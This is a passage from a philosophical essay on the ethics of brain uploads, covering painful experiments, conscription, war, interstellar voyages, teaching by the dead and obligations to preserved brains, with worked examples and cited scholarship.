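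Hanson may well be right about how uploads would feel, because those who minded ending after an afternoon would rarely agree to make spurs. Most spurs in use would therefore come from people who did not mind. Their calm would be good evidence about them, but weak evidence about whether it would be right to use Irene this way, who was never asked.

### Volunteering a copy for pain

Sandberg raises a harder case in Live Science. A human emulation might volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment, knowing that the experimenters would delete the suffering copy and replace it with a backup. He considers it an open question whether this would be moral. Current views on self-experimentation rule it out on the grounds that some things are never acceptable for the sake of science. But Sandberg notes that people's ideas of unacceptable risk and suffering have changed over time.

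Suppose an upload agrees to help researchers study severe burns. They will save its state at noon, cause it intense pain for an hour, delete it and restart it from the saved state. It will remember agreeing to the experiment but not the pain. These terms seem generous, since the experiment is valuable and leaves no lasting trace on the volunteer.

Deleting the burned copy after its hour of pain prevents a bad memory, but the copy has already felt the pain. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered a drug that would paralyse a surgical patient and later erase the memory of the operation, without stopping the pain. Few people would accept it as a substitute for an anaesthetic, even though they would wake up with no complaint.

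It also matters whether the volunteer makes a copy of itself. If only one upload exists, the volunteer expects to go through the pain and then forget it, so it is at least risking itself. If it makes a copy for the experiment and spends the hour in the garden, it has arranged for somebody else to suffer. The copy remembers volunteering and so has some responsibility for the agreement, but it may feel differently once the pain starts. The experimenters would have to treat the copy as their research subject and stop if it wanted to.

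An ordinary volunteer who leaves an experiment goes home. If the researchers planned to delete the copy at one o'clock, letting it withdraw at ten past twelve would only bring the deletion forward. To give it a real choice, they would have to stop the pain and let it go on living if it wanted to, so they would need to set aside a computer for it before the experiment began.

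## May uploaded dead people be sent to war or into space?

Suppose Nadia, an army helicopter pilot, dies of leukaemia at 41. She paid to have her brain preserved because she hoped to see her twelve-year-old daughter again. Thirty years later, a government scans the brain. The army wants to put copies of the upload in armed robots, and the space agency wants to send one to another star. Both jobs are dangerous and far from help, and neither offers a practical way to resign, because an upload couldn't leave in the middle of a battle or a voyage between stars.

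### What the agencies would gain

A living astronaut needs roughly five kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, or more than 180 tonnes over a century without recycling. Accelerating each kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 125 million kilowatt-hours. An upload would need only a computer, spare parts and electricity, and could run slowly or pause during uneventful years.

The army would mainly gain bodies it could repair and skills it could copy. Hanson told Gizmodo that uploads in physical jobs would have robotic bodies "with sizes and shapes matched to their tasks". A robot that lost a leg could have a new one by the evening. Nadia's upload would have to learn to fly aircraft thirty years newer than hers, but the army could train it once and then copy it.

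Armies and space agencies should first have to show that they need a person. If ordinary software could fly the ship or clear the minefield, they would have no good reason to endanger a mind that might suffer. The other arguments matter only if some jobs need human judgement and are too remote for a human to do by radio.

### What a backup saves

Suppose an army runs an upload on a computer inside a robot and saves the upload's state before each patrol. Two weeks into one patrol, a shell destroys the robot and its computer. Technicians start the saved state in a new robot. The upload remembers everything up to the morning it left, but it has lost those two weeks, including a friendship it made and a massacre that only it had seen.

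*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) notes that some people might accept Hanson's comparison with a forgotten party here. The comparison is fair if only one upload of Nadia is running. But the backup doesn't prevent the fear and pain before the shell hit, and the lost period might be much longer than a fortnight. At ten times human speed, an upload experiences 140 subjective days in two weeks. An enemy could also jam the radio and stop the robot from sending new saves, so the upload would be most likely to lose its memories of the longest and worst battles.

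The comparison doesn't hold when there are several copies. Suppose 100 copies fight for three months and the enemy then destroys 40 of them. The army can start 40 more from the original file, but the new copies won't have any memory of those three months, which amounted to ten years of experience across the 40 that were lost. The survivors would serve with newcomers who had their friends' voices but didn't remember them.

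A backup also protects a soldier only if somebody runs it, since an upload that stays in storage forever is hardly better off than one that has died. The army has a strong reason to restore a good pilot during a war, but much less reason afterwards.

Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so "a hundred million times" if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. That condition is demanding, because at least one upload of Nadia would have to be free to go home to her daughter. Someone who would die to stop an invasion also might not want to die to find out whether a road was mined, and commanders would be more likely to ask her to do that if they thought she would lose only a fortnight of experience.

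### Conscripting the dead

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that a democratic state may conscript people only to defend liberty itself, and that the risks should fall more or less evenly on all members of society over their lives, without avoidable class bias. Defenders of conscription usually make three arguments, all of which apply poorly to Nadia's upload: citizens owe their state some service, they have shared in the benefits of its protection, and a fair lottery can decide who goes.

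Nadia's citizenship ended when she died. If the state refuses the upload a vote and a passport for that reason, it can't then conscript the upload as a citizen. The argument that the upload owes service in return for benefits depends on whether the upload is Nadia. If it is, she enjoyed her country's protection for 41 years, but she also served in its army. If the upload is someone new, it has received nothing except being started, and the case of Daniel's upload showed that this creates no duty to work.

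A lottery would be the fairest way to choose soldiers, but also the method the army would least want to use. If the army needs 10,000 soldiers and a million people are eligible, each has a one per cent chance of going. If it made 10,000 copies of Nadia instead, it could eliminate the risk to the living, but she would be sent every time. Voters might well approve, since the dead can't vote and using copies would keep voters' own children at home.

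This is arguably fair if the upload is Nadia, because she has had much more life than a nineteen-year-old conscript, although 41 years is not a long life either. If the upload is a new person, it has had less life than the conscript, whatever it remembers.

Conscription would be easier to defend for uploads that already lived as citizens, with homes, wages and votes, if an invader threatened both the computers they ran on and the cities of the living. The state could enter them in the same draft lottery as the living, with the same exemption for conscientious objectors. It could not fairly start running uploads in order to conscript them.

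### Capture

Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, a prisoner of war has to give only a name, rank, date of birth and serial number. The captor may not use torture to learn more, and must release prisoners once active hostilities end. These rules assume that each prisoner is one person, and that a captor can reach a prisoner's memories only by asking questions.

An enemy that captured Nadia's upload could search its files for some memories without questioning her. It could also make 1,000 copies and interrogate them at 100 times human speed. In one day, the copies would together live through 100,000 days of interrogation, or about 274 years. After the war, the enemy could return the robot with the upload inside and keep a copy of the file, and nobody at the border would be able to tell.

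Capturing one copy would also endanger the others. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could exploit in every copy of the same mind. An enemy interrogator could run the kind of test Caplan imagined for employers. An upload of Nadia that had never enlisted and was living near her daughter would have the same weaknesses as the captured one.

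The chance to capture uploads might even become a reason to attack. Bostrom and Shulman observe that massacring a human population destroys its economic production, while hacking or replacing a digital population can transfer that production to the conqueror. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) similarly concludes that brain emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing power, but more likely to destabilise world politics if others could easily steal it.

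The army might fit each robot with an explosive charge that would destroy the upload's computer if the robot were captured. This would prevent much of the suffering that could follow capture, but a commander who controlled the charge could also use it to kill deserters. Giving the upload control would be better, although an enemy could still disable the charge or steal a backup from a base.

### Fighting an army of copies

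Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) defended the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just, because each is a danger to the other. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that this right depends on both sides sharing the risk. In his view, an army that can kill without danger to itself is no longer acting in self-defence, and its work should become more like policing.

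Suppose a copy of Nadia faces a nineteen-year-old conscript. If each destroys the other, the army will restore Nadia's upload from that morning's save, but the conscript will stay dead. On Kahn's argument, the upload seems to have lost some of its right to shoot. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), rejected Walzer's equality for a different reason. He held that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally have no right to kill people who are justly defending themselves. On his view, having a backup does not determine who may fight. If the conscript is an invader, the upload may defend its country against him, much as a police officer wearing a bulletproof vest may still act in self-defence.

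McMahan seems right about who may fight, but Kahn's argument still bears on how they should fight. A soldier may see a figure in a doorway who could be holding a rifle or a broom. A living soldier who waits for a better look may die, but an upload with a recent backup has less to lose, so it should wait longer before it shoots. If commanders insisted on this, uploads could save many civilians, which is probably the best moral argument for using them.

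The philosopher Bradley Strawser made a related argument for remotely piloted aircraft in *Moral Predators* (2010). He held that commanders should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary risk, and so should use such aircraft if they work as well as crewed ones. The argument is persuasive because the aircraft has no life to lose. It does not carry over to a conscious upload, because sending one instead of a living pilot shifts part of the danger to somebody else.

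Copies would also complicate proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose a warehouse of computers runs 500 upload soldiers and 200,000 civilian uploads, and a missile could kill them all. The government that owns the warehouse could start another 200,000 civilian copies there in an afternoon to make an attack harder to justify. If the copies count as civilians, a state can enlarge its shield at will, but if they don't, attackers can kill them freely. The law of war already forbids using civilians as shields but still requires attackers to consider harm to them. Extending both rules to uploads would be the least bad answer, though attackers would have to guess how many people were inside, because the warehouse would look like any other from the air.

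### Wars that cost the living little

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant expected citizens who had a say in the matter to hesitate before starting a war, because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. *Drafting Support for War* (Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, 2011) gives his argument some support. In its survey experiments in the United States, the prospect of conscription reduced public support for a war. If an army fought with copies of Nadia, voters would still have to pay for the war, but few would fear for their children.

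Shulman describes an extreme case in which either of two powers could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For people who care about their own survival, this would be a catastrophe. For what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its aims, losing 90 per cent would be like the routine deletion and replacement of copies. The threat of retaliation would therefore do little to restrain it.

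He also explains how a state might get such an army. It could test copies of one saved state in staged situations until it was sure of their loyalty, and then copy that state as often as it liked. It could also replace each soldier with a fresh copy after a short period of service, before the soldier became disillusioned with the war. The state would then lose the protection that mutinies and refusals sometimes give against a criminal government.

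In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that selection would favour uploads that peacefully accept being copied and ended, but probably not strongly enough to produce loyal devotion to a group. An army may not need devotion to a cause, however. *Collections* (2021), an essay on soldiers' lives through history, reports that studies since the Second World War have mostly found that soldiers hold together under fire because they don't want to let down the others in their unit, rather than out of patriotism. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects uploads to copy whole teams together, and his chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) predicts that they would base their identity more on their team than on their individual abilities. An army could therefore copy a helicopter crew who trusted each other and get much of the cohesion that Shulman describes.

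That would also make it harder for Nadia's upload to refuse. It might think the war was wrong and still go, because the rest of its crew was going.

If sending uploads to war made governments less afraid of casualties, they could sometimes do good, for example by stopping a massacre they now ignore. But unjust wars would also become easier to wage, so something else would have to restrain governments. Bostrom and Shulman propose that several groups in society should jointly supervise any autonomous AI military force. They are mainly worried about coups, but joint supervision could also make it harder for one leader to send an army of copies abroad.

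### A hundred years that feel like one

The space agency plans to send Nadia's upload to a star ten light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light. The voyage will take 100 years. At a hundredth of human speed, it will feel like 100 × 0.01 = 1 year. The agency could choose other speeds:

| Speed of the run | The voyage feels like | A 20-year wait for a reply feels like | A 10-minute warning feels like |
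|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 years | 20 years | 10 minutes |
| One tenth | 10 years | 2 years | 1 minute |
| One hundredth | 1 year | 73 days | 6 seconds |
| One thousandth | 37 days | 7 days | 0.6 seconds |

Once the ship arrives, the upload must wait 20 years for a reply from Earth, because a radio message takes ten years each way. Running the upload slowly makes the wait bearable but leaves it almost no time to deal with a fault, so the ship would need automatic systems that could speed the upload up in an emergency.

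Slowing the upload does not slow down anyone at home. Nadia's daughter is 42 when the ship leaves and 83 after five months of the upload's time. The ship arrives after one year of the upload's time, and by then everyone the upload knew has died. Nadia had hoped to see her daughter again, and this voyage would defeat that hope almost as completely as if the government had left Nadia's brain in storage.

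The upload would also be alone. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Basner and colleagues (2014) found that one reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two showed no signs of distress. All six were healthy volunteers who had company and knew they could leave, so the experiment gives little idea of how someone would cope alone with no way home. It does suggest that people with similar training may react very differently.

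Unlike a living astronaut, an upload could relieve its loneliness by copying itself. The copy would remember agreeing to the voyage, but it would have been created on board to keep someone else company. It might also be a poor companion at first, since the two would share the same memories. If they fell out, they would be stuck together, and neither would have more right than the other to delete its companion. It would be better to send a crew of different people who had met beforehand and agreed to travel together.

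### Does agreeing to the launch cover the voyage?

People sometimes validly agree to work they can't leave for a while. A doctor who spends the winter at an Antarctic station knows that no aircraft may be able to fetch her for months. The work has a known end, other people have done it before, and the life she left will mostly still be there. If the upload's voyage lasts one subjective year, it is about as long as a long Antarctic winter, but nobody has made such a voyage before, and most of the life the upload left will be gone.

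The upload must therefore be able to reconsider its agreement. The ship can't turn back without an enormous amount of fuel, but the upload could still change how fast it runs, pause until arrival, or end its life if it found the voyage unbearable. It might even go home by radio. Bostrom and Shulman hold that moving from one computer to another can satisfy a person's interest in survival, and need not be morally objectionable if the person consents. Whether the upload could do this in practice would depend on the transmitter. If its state filled a thousand terabytes, a link that carried a million bits a second would need about 250 years to send it. A link a thousand times faster would need about three months, so an agency that chose the slower transmitter to save money would be taking away the upload's way home.

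Sending an upload into space also puts it out of reach of the law. In a story in Lightspeed, a science fiction magazine, an android has 48 hours to raise money for a court application to recognise her as a person. If she fails, a ship will take her away to be destroyed and, in her words, "on launch, I will be beyond the jurisdiction of this court." An upload that claimed to have agreed under pressure would need a hearing before launch, because a judge could do very little for it afterwards.

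Competition would encourage space agencies to hurry. Bostrom and Shulman expect growing populations of robots and digital minds to make unclaimed resources in space much more valuable, and they suggest supplementing the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict. A state that feared losing a planet to its rival would be tempted to launch whichever upload was ready.

### How Bob stops being property

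Dennis E. Taylor's novel *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)* (2016) follows a dead man through all of these problems. In the opening chapter, published in German in *Ich bin viele* (2018), software engineer Bob Johansson pays a company to freeze his head until doctors can revive him, perhaps in a newly grown body. A friend objects that everyone Bob knows will be dead. Bob answers that he doesn't believe in an afterlife, so he would rather risk waking up to the unknown. A car kills him soon afterwards.

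Bob wakes 117 years later as an upload, in a theocracy that has replaced the United States. According to FictionDB's *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*, the law denies frozen people any rights, and Bob is the property of the state. If he refuses to run an interstellar probe, the state will switch him off. His willingness to take a risk in 2016 can't count as agreement to this, because he accepted an uncertain future in return for medical treatment and said nothing about a job.

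The state controls Bob with programming that manages his emotions and keeps him compliant, and with a bomb on his ship that someone else can detonate, according to SuperSummary's *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*. Bob also has to hide his atheism from a minister who inspects him. After leaving, he disarms the bomb and builds a simulated home, with a cat and a butler, to keep himself sane. He later makes copies, which choose their own names and develop different personalities. When one of them, Riker, returns to the solar system, a minister recites a phrase meant to force him to obey. Bob had removed that programming before he copied himself, and Riker answers with an obscenity, according to TV Tropes' *Funny / We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*.

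Bob's character hardly changes between the laboratory and deep space. He becomes independent because he gains control of his own hardware, program and copies. This is a useful argument against a state that calls its upload mere equipment, since the same mind would be a person or property depending on who held the detonator. Riker later rescues the survivors of a war on Earth and organises ships to take them to new worlds. Nobody can compel him to, so his help is much more clearly his own choice than anything Bob did for the state.

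The novel makes freedom look safer than it might be. Bob is kind, and he is the only one of five candidates to get through selection. The authorities eliminated the others for mental instability or on religious grounds, so readers mostly see the process through the person it suited. Another country's probe carries a hostile upload called Medeiros, who attacks Bob on his first mission. A state that worried about Medeiros would want a better bomb for destroying its own probes, and it is reasonable to worry about armed probes that can copy themselves. It would be safer not to arm them, since the makers of an unarmed explorer have less reason to keep the means to destroy it.

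### When could a volunteer go?

Nadia's upload might want to fly again. For its agreement to count, it would first need to spend some time as a civilian, on a computer that neither agency controlled, and have a chance to meet Nadia's daughter. It would also have to be told the truth about the war or the voyage. The army would have to ask each copy separately, away from its crew, and limit how long it served, measured in the time the copy experienced. An organisation outside the army should hold the backups and have a duty to restore them. A copy that refused an unlawful order should keep its post, because otherwise the army could replace it with a backup saved when the upload was more obedient.

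On a starship, the upload should control how fast it runs, its own program and the switch that stops it. It should also have a transmitter good enough to send it home and companions it chose before the launch. A volunteer could reasonably accept the voyage under those conditions, because it would bear most of the danger itself. The main objection is that the agency has to keep its promises for a century or more, and the upload might send itself back to Earth when nobody is maintaining the receiver.

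Military service is much harder to justify. Living soldiers accept the risk of death and torture, but none of them risks 274 years of interrogation in a day, and no army could guarantee that an enemy would never capture its files. A volunteer also can't consent for the people its copies would fight, or for the civilians who would suffer if wars became easier to start. These objections would remain even if every copy were eager to serve. They apply less to unarmed work such as clearing mines or rescuing the wounded, provided the upload carried nothing that would let an enemy copy it. Nadia's upload could do this work without making it easier for its government to attack anyone.

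## May the dead be made to teach?

Teaching would not expose an upload to the dangers of a battlefield or a starship, and the dead already do some teaching. Medical students learn from donated bodies, museum visitors question recordings of Holocaust survivors, and a Canadian university has run a course using a dead professor's recorded lectures. These teachers and their families agreed to very different things.

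### What earlier teachers agreed to

The body donors of Tzu Chi University in Taiwan gave unusually clear permission. Guo-Fang Tseng, who has directed the university's Silent Mentor Program since 1997, describes it in *When Our Medical Students Learn Anatomy, They See a Person*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Taiwanese students used to dissect unclaimed bodies without knowing whose they were. Tzu Chi asks people to will their bodies to the school, with their families' consent. Students visit the family at home to learn who the donor was, and work at a table that carries the donor's name and photograph. At the end of the semester they put the organs back, sew up the skin and help place the body in its coffin. By 2019, according to Tzu Chi, nearly 40,000 people had signed up, and staff had used 343 bodies in anatomy classes and 609 in surgical training. A family that has met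 the students would probably notice if the body went elsewhere, a protection the donors in Phoenix lacked.

The survivors in Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, agreed specifically to answer strangers' questions after their deaths. Each answered about 1,000 questions on camera, and the foundation stored every answer as a separate clip. Software turns a visitor's question into search terms and plays the clip that fits best. Interviewees could take breaks or stop recording, and the foundation promised not to edit or censor any answer. But staff correct bad matches, so they have some influence over what a dead survivor appears to reply. Sam Harris, whose sister hid him in a concentration camp, took part so that a hundred years from now "people can look you in the face, ask a question". Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, quotes him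 and several others with similar reasons.

Even permission this specific does not cover everything people may later do with a recording. In June 2026 scholars were still discussing principles for such testimonies. The programme of their symposium, American University of Paris' *Principles for Ethical Use of Digital Testimonies of Victims and Witnesses* (2026), includes a talk on whether processing survivors' "bio-signals" intrudes on their privacy.

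François-Marc Gagnon's permission is much less clear. Gagnon, an art historian, recorded lectures for an online course at Concordia University in Montreal and died in March 2019. In January 2021 a student, Aaron Ansuini, looked for his email address and found an "In Memoriam" page. A spokesperson told The Concordian (*An eConcordia class is continuing to use online course content*) that Gagnon had developed the course some time before his death and that such courses were made to last. He therefore probably expected the university to reuse his lectures, but that is weaker than agreeing to teach after his death. His family was pleased that students were still learning from him, according to Times Higher Education's *Dead professor’s course alerts faculty to Covid-era rights* (2021). Aaron Nisenson, a lawyer for the American Association of University Professors, said his organisation would generally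 consider such a course unacceptable.

BBC Maestro sells an online course of 11 lessons on writing mysteries, taught by a likeness of Agatha Christie. AI blends her likeness with the performance of an actor, Vivien Keene (Engadget's *The BBC used AI (and an actor)*), and scholars put together the teaching from Christie's own words. Christie died in 1976 and could not have foreseen the course. BBC Studios' *The Mystery of Agatha Christie's Writing Methods Brought to Life* cites the "full support and approval" of her family. Her relatives may well know what she would have liked, but her great-grandson also runs Agatha Christie Limited, which has a commercial interest in her fame. The course resembles what Divon and Pentzold call spectral labor.

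### The imitation of Daniel Dennett

Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and their colleagues asked the American philosopher Daniel Dennett for permission to build an AI imitation of him, and they completed it before he died in 2024. Strasser told Vice that one advantage of imitating a living philosopher was that they could ask him about the imitation's answers (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*).

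*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes how researchers gave the language model GPT-3 further training on writings supplied by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, they took four answers from the model, without choosing the best, and asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

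| Who judged | Number of people | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% (1.20 out of 5) |
| Random guessing | | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80 per cent right. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3, so a new imitation would presumably be harder to spot. But the judges only read finished answers, and a student who could question the imitation for a whole term would have more chances to detect it.

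The researchers recommended getting permission, labelling such models clearly and being cautious about releasing them. Dennett went much further in a 2023 essay, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, calling for a legal ban on "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. The Philosophical Disquisitions post *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that his experience with the imitation may have contributed to his unease, though this is a guess. A university that wanted to use the model with students today could hardly rely on the permission he gave for the experiment.

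All five cases use bodies, recordings or imitations, so none of the teachers could feel anything while teaching. A woman whose husband had died at 52 told Tzu Chi's students that she would rather they made 20 practice cuts on him than a mistake on a patient. Her offer harms nobody, because he cannot feel the cuts. If trainee doctors practised giving bad news to a conscious upload of him, it might hear 20 times that it was dying. The cases are useful evidence about consent, honesty and reputation, but not about how a running mind would fare as a teacher.

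### Do students have to know?

Miriam's upload in Cardiff agreed to teach history eighty years after her death. Unlike Gagnon, it could answer email, so its students would not have Ansuini's problem of writing to a teacher who could not reply. They might still feel deceived if nobody told them it was an upload.

Concordia at first said there should have been no confusion about who was teaching (CKPG Today's *Concordia University says lectures from dead professor were ‘teaching tool’* (2021)). The course outline listed another academic, Marco Deyasi, as the instructor and credited Gagnon only with the lectures. But Gagnon's name and face appeared throughout the course platform, and the one email Ansuini had received was unsigned. The spokesperson compared the lectures to a textbook, and few students would feel deceived on learning that a textbook's author was dead. Ansuini answered that teachers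 are different because he needs a connection with the people who teach him. His objection is sound when a course lets students believe the lecturer is available. Concordia could have avoided the problem with one sentence saying that Gagnon had died, and it added a biography after Ansuini complained.

Miriam's students would have other reasons to want the truth about their teacher. If the university had filled gaps in her scan with a model trained to imitate her, their teacher might invent a memory of an archive Miriam never visited. Some students might also refuse to attend her classes if they knew she was not free to leave.

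The upload might prefer to keep its origin private, as a living lecturer may with an illness, and it might fear that students would treat it worse if they knew. Gamber watched twenty people question a recording of the survivor Renée Firestone and found that they felt freer to ask sensitive questions than they probably would have face to face. This is harmless with a recording and may help people learn, but a student who mistook an upload for a recording could be cruel without realising it. Students should therefore also know that the upload may have feelings. Its wish for privacy would be a reason to keep Miriam's medical records and family letters out of the course, but it could not justify hiding her death while the university used her name to attract students.

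### Changing one's mind after death

An imitation can make a person seem more consistent than he was, because it learns from what he has already written. On a question about robots, the Dennett experts preferred the model's answers to Dennett's own, apparently because his seemed to conflict with his early work.

The survivors' recordings are rightly fixed, since they are meant to preserve what each person remembered, but a scholar is expected to correct her work. Suppose Miriam blamed a massacre on a general in her best-known book, and documents in an archive that opened after her death show that he tried to prevent it. Her upload reads them and wants to publish a correction. The university sells a popular course based on the book and would prefer that the upload wait.

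The university could also restart the upload from a state saved before it read the documents. The upload would then sincerely and enthusiastically teach something the university knew to be false. This would deceive both the students and the upload, and it would use the upload as a recording, because the upload would not be allowed to follow the evidence.

If the upload is Miriam, she is correcting her own book. If it is someone new, it is an unusually well-informed critic and should speak under its own name, as should the upload of Samuel the pacifist. Living authors have no right to be protected from refutation, so Miriam has none either.

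Readers would also need to know which copy had written something, because the copies in Cardiff and Lyon might study the same documents and disagree. If they agreed, that would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated historians, because both copies learned how to judge documents during the same life.

### New work and the right to stop

Sam Trosow, a Canadian law professor, told Times Higher Education that academics in Canada usually own their classroom presentations, and Nisenson said that most American institutions had reaffirmed similar policies. But a cyberpsychologist writing for the University of Helsinki says that lectures recorded during the Covid-19 lockdowns often became university property. These disputes are about work that someone finished while alive, whereas an upload could write new books.

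British copyright normally lasts for seventy years after the author's death. Miriam's own books would have lost their protection ten years before anyone scanned her. If a court decided that she was the author of the upload's new book, the book's copyright would have expired before the upload wrote it. If the court instead treated the book as the output of a computer, the 1988 copyright act, as Parliament passed it, would give the rights to whoever arranged for the book to be produced, probably the university.

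Neither result is fair to the upload, which did the research and the writing. The university can reasonably ask for a share of the income to cover the cost of the computer, but paying for a historian's office does not make a university the author of her books. Miriam's heirs have a good claim to her unpublished papers and a much weaker one to the chapters the upload wrote.

The upload may also stop teaching, or refuse to start, as the copy in Toronto did. It would be fair for it to give a term's notice so that its students can finish their course. The university should not then replace it with a copy started from an earlier save. If the university wants to keep using recordings of the upload's lectures, it can ask the upload, which Concordia could not do with Gagnon after his death.

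### Dead professors and living ones

The Helsinki essay asks whether students would rather learn physics from a realistic simulation of Stephen Hawking or from a recent PhD graduate. It also warns that simulations of famous people would preserve their prejudices and outdated ideas. The essay offers no data, but simple arithmetic suggests that permanent posts for the dead would be a problem even if universities granted few of them.

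Suppose a department has 30 posts and each living lecturer stays for 30 years, so that on average one post becomes vacant every year. One in ten of the lecturers who leave then stays on permanently as an upload. If the department doesn't grow, the share of posts held by uploads after *t* years is roughly

1 − e^(−0.1*t*/30)

That is 28 per cent after a century and 63 per cent after three centuries. Copying would make things worse, because a thousand universities could hire the same physicist.

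Uploaded teachers could affect the living through their influence as well as by taking jobs. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied fields in which an eminent life scientist had died early. Afterwards, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' work was disproportionately likely to be highly cited. This suggests that a leading scientist's presence can discourage newcomers, even unintentionally. Uploading might also prevent the drop in the collaborators' output, since they evidently depended on the scientist.

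Living lecturers who object to dead colleagues would be protecting their own jobs. The Philosophical Disquisitions post suggests that educated people may fear counterfeit people for a similar reason, because AI could erode their advantage over less skilled workers. But it also predicts that the technology's owners would gain the most, which here might mean the company that rented out the physicist.

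A ban on hiring uploads would be unfair to those that were conscious and wanted to work. Universities could instead limit how long anyone, living or uploaded, may hold a permanent post, measuring the time as that person experiences it. An upload that reached the limit could still give lectures and write books, but would no longer vote on appointments or decide which papers a journal accepts.

### Who should teach after death?

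Witnesses to history might seem the best candidates for teaching. A recording can't answer a question that no interviewer thought of, and Gamber needed several questions to learn what had happened to each member of Firestone's family. An upload of a survivor could answer almost any question.

But answering was painful. Harris told an interviewer that he sweated through a T-shirt every hour, and that to describe a hanging he imagined himself back in front of it. He answered questions for days so that later visitors could hear him without his having to go through it again. An upload would have to remember the hanging for each new class. For witnesses to atrocities, a recording is usually the kinder way to teach, and an upload should answer further questions only if it wants to.

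People who love teaching have a better reason to volunteer. Tseng plans to become a silent mentor himself: "For my last lectures, I will lie down." Several women whose husbands' bodies went to the programme plan to do the same, having seen how the students behaved. Future volunteers could be similarly well informed if, unlike Miriam when she signed, they had studied under an upload for years and watched how the university treated it.

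The strongest case for letting the dead teach is when their knowledge would otherwise disappear. Suppose the last fluent speaker of a language dies, leaving a short dictionary and a few hours of tape. An imitation trained on these would have to make up most of the language, but an accurate upload would still speak it. The upload would not take a living teacher's job, because nobody else could do it. Once enough students spoke the language well, they could teach it, and the upload could stop without the language dying out.

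## What do the living owe to the minds they hold?

Unlike the uploads in the earlier cases, Tomasz, a retired baker, has no skills that anyone would pay for. He pays a charity to preserve his brain because he hopes to live again, and after his death the charity keeps it in a cold store with 300 others. A century later, the charity could scan the brain and start an upload, but it would earn nothing from this and would then have someone to look after.

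### Must anyone wake him?

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox thinker, regarded resurrection as a collective duty of the living to the dead, not just something to believe in or hope for (Chepurin and Dubilet, *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, 2023). He thought God would raise the dead through human work, and he took Christ's resurrection as a call to begin it. *What Was Man Created For?* (1990), the English selection of his writings, calls this project the "common task". He based the duty on kinship, asking each person to see himself as a son of all the dead fathers, "not a vagrant in the crowd" (translated in *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*).

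On Fedorov's view, the living are in debt to the dead, so Daniel's manufacturer was wrong to treat him as the debtor and want labour in return for reviving him. But an unconditional duty to raise the dead would require reviving even people who had forbidden it. It also assumes that the person who wakes is the one who died. If Tomasz's upload would be someone new, starting it might fulfil his wish, but it would not bring him back, and nobody owes existence to a person who does not yet exist. Almost everyone who has died also left no brain to scan, so uploading could not revive them.

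Bostrom and Shulman think a case can be made that the dead can benefit when others carry out their wishes, promote their values or build replicas of them. If advanced AI creates enormous wealth, they find it very plausible that past generations should receive some consideration, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's share. Such a share might one day pay for reviving Tomasz, but the charity cannot plan on it.

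The charity has a narrower duty because Tomasz paid it. No organisation can honestly promise revival, since nobody knows how to do it, but a charity can promise to guard a brain and to attempt revival if a good method appears. If it made that promise, it can't later leave Tomasz in the store just because bakers are not in demand. Even someone who thinks the dead cannot be wronged can accept this, because living clients rely on the charity to keep its word. The promise is hard to enforce. After a century, Tomasz's estate has closed and his children are dead, so nobody may be left who can sue. An independent trustee with a duty to speak for the stored dead would help.

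If uploading is survival, the duty becomes much stronger once the method is safe and cheap. Leaving Tomasz in storage would then be like leaving a patient under anaesthetic after surgery is over.

### Reasons to wait

The charity might have a choice of methods. Practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues thought that, of the ways to revive people preserved by today's methods, emulation was the most likely to arrive first. They thought molecular nanotechnology, which would repair the tissue itself, was almost as likely to be feasible. Scanning would probably destroy the brain, so an early upload would rule out a later repair. That matters a great deal if Tomasz believed that uploading was death. Preservation companies could ask their clients now which methods they would accept.

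The result might also be badly damaged. McKenzie's team asked how long after cardiac arrest, if cooling began within minutes, there would be a 50 per cent chance that it was impossible to trace 95 per cent of synapses to their cells. Most answers ranged from "three to six hours" to "two to five days". The charity could examine samples of Tomasz's brain under a microscope before deciding. Seventeen of 21 respondents said that good images of the connections could convince them that the important information had most likely survived, but four said no such measurement could.

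Waiting to upload a brain risks losing it. In the 1970s, bodies in the care of the Cryonics Society of California thawed in a cemetery vault after the money ran out. Suppose Tomasz's charity has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing his brain. The charity estimates that an upload started now has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and that better methods would raise this to 80 per cent in 50 years and 90 per cent in 100.

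| When the charity acts | Chance the brain is still there | Chance of a sound upload if it is | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| In 50 years | 61% | 80% | 48% |
| In 100 years | 37% | 90% | 33% |

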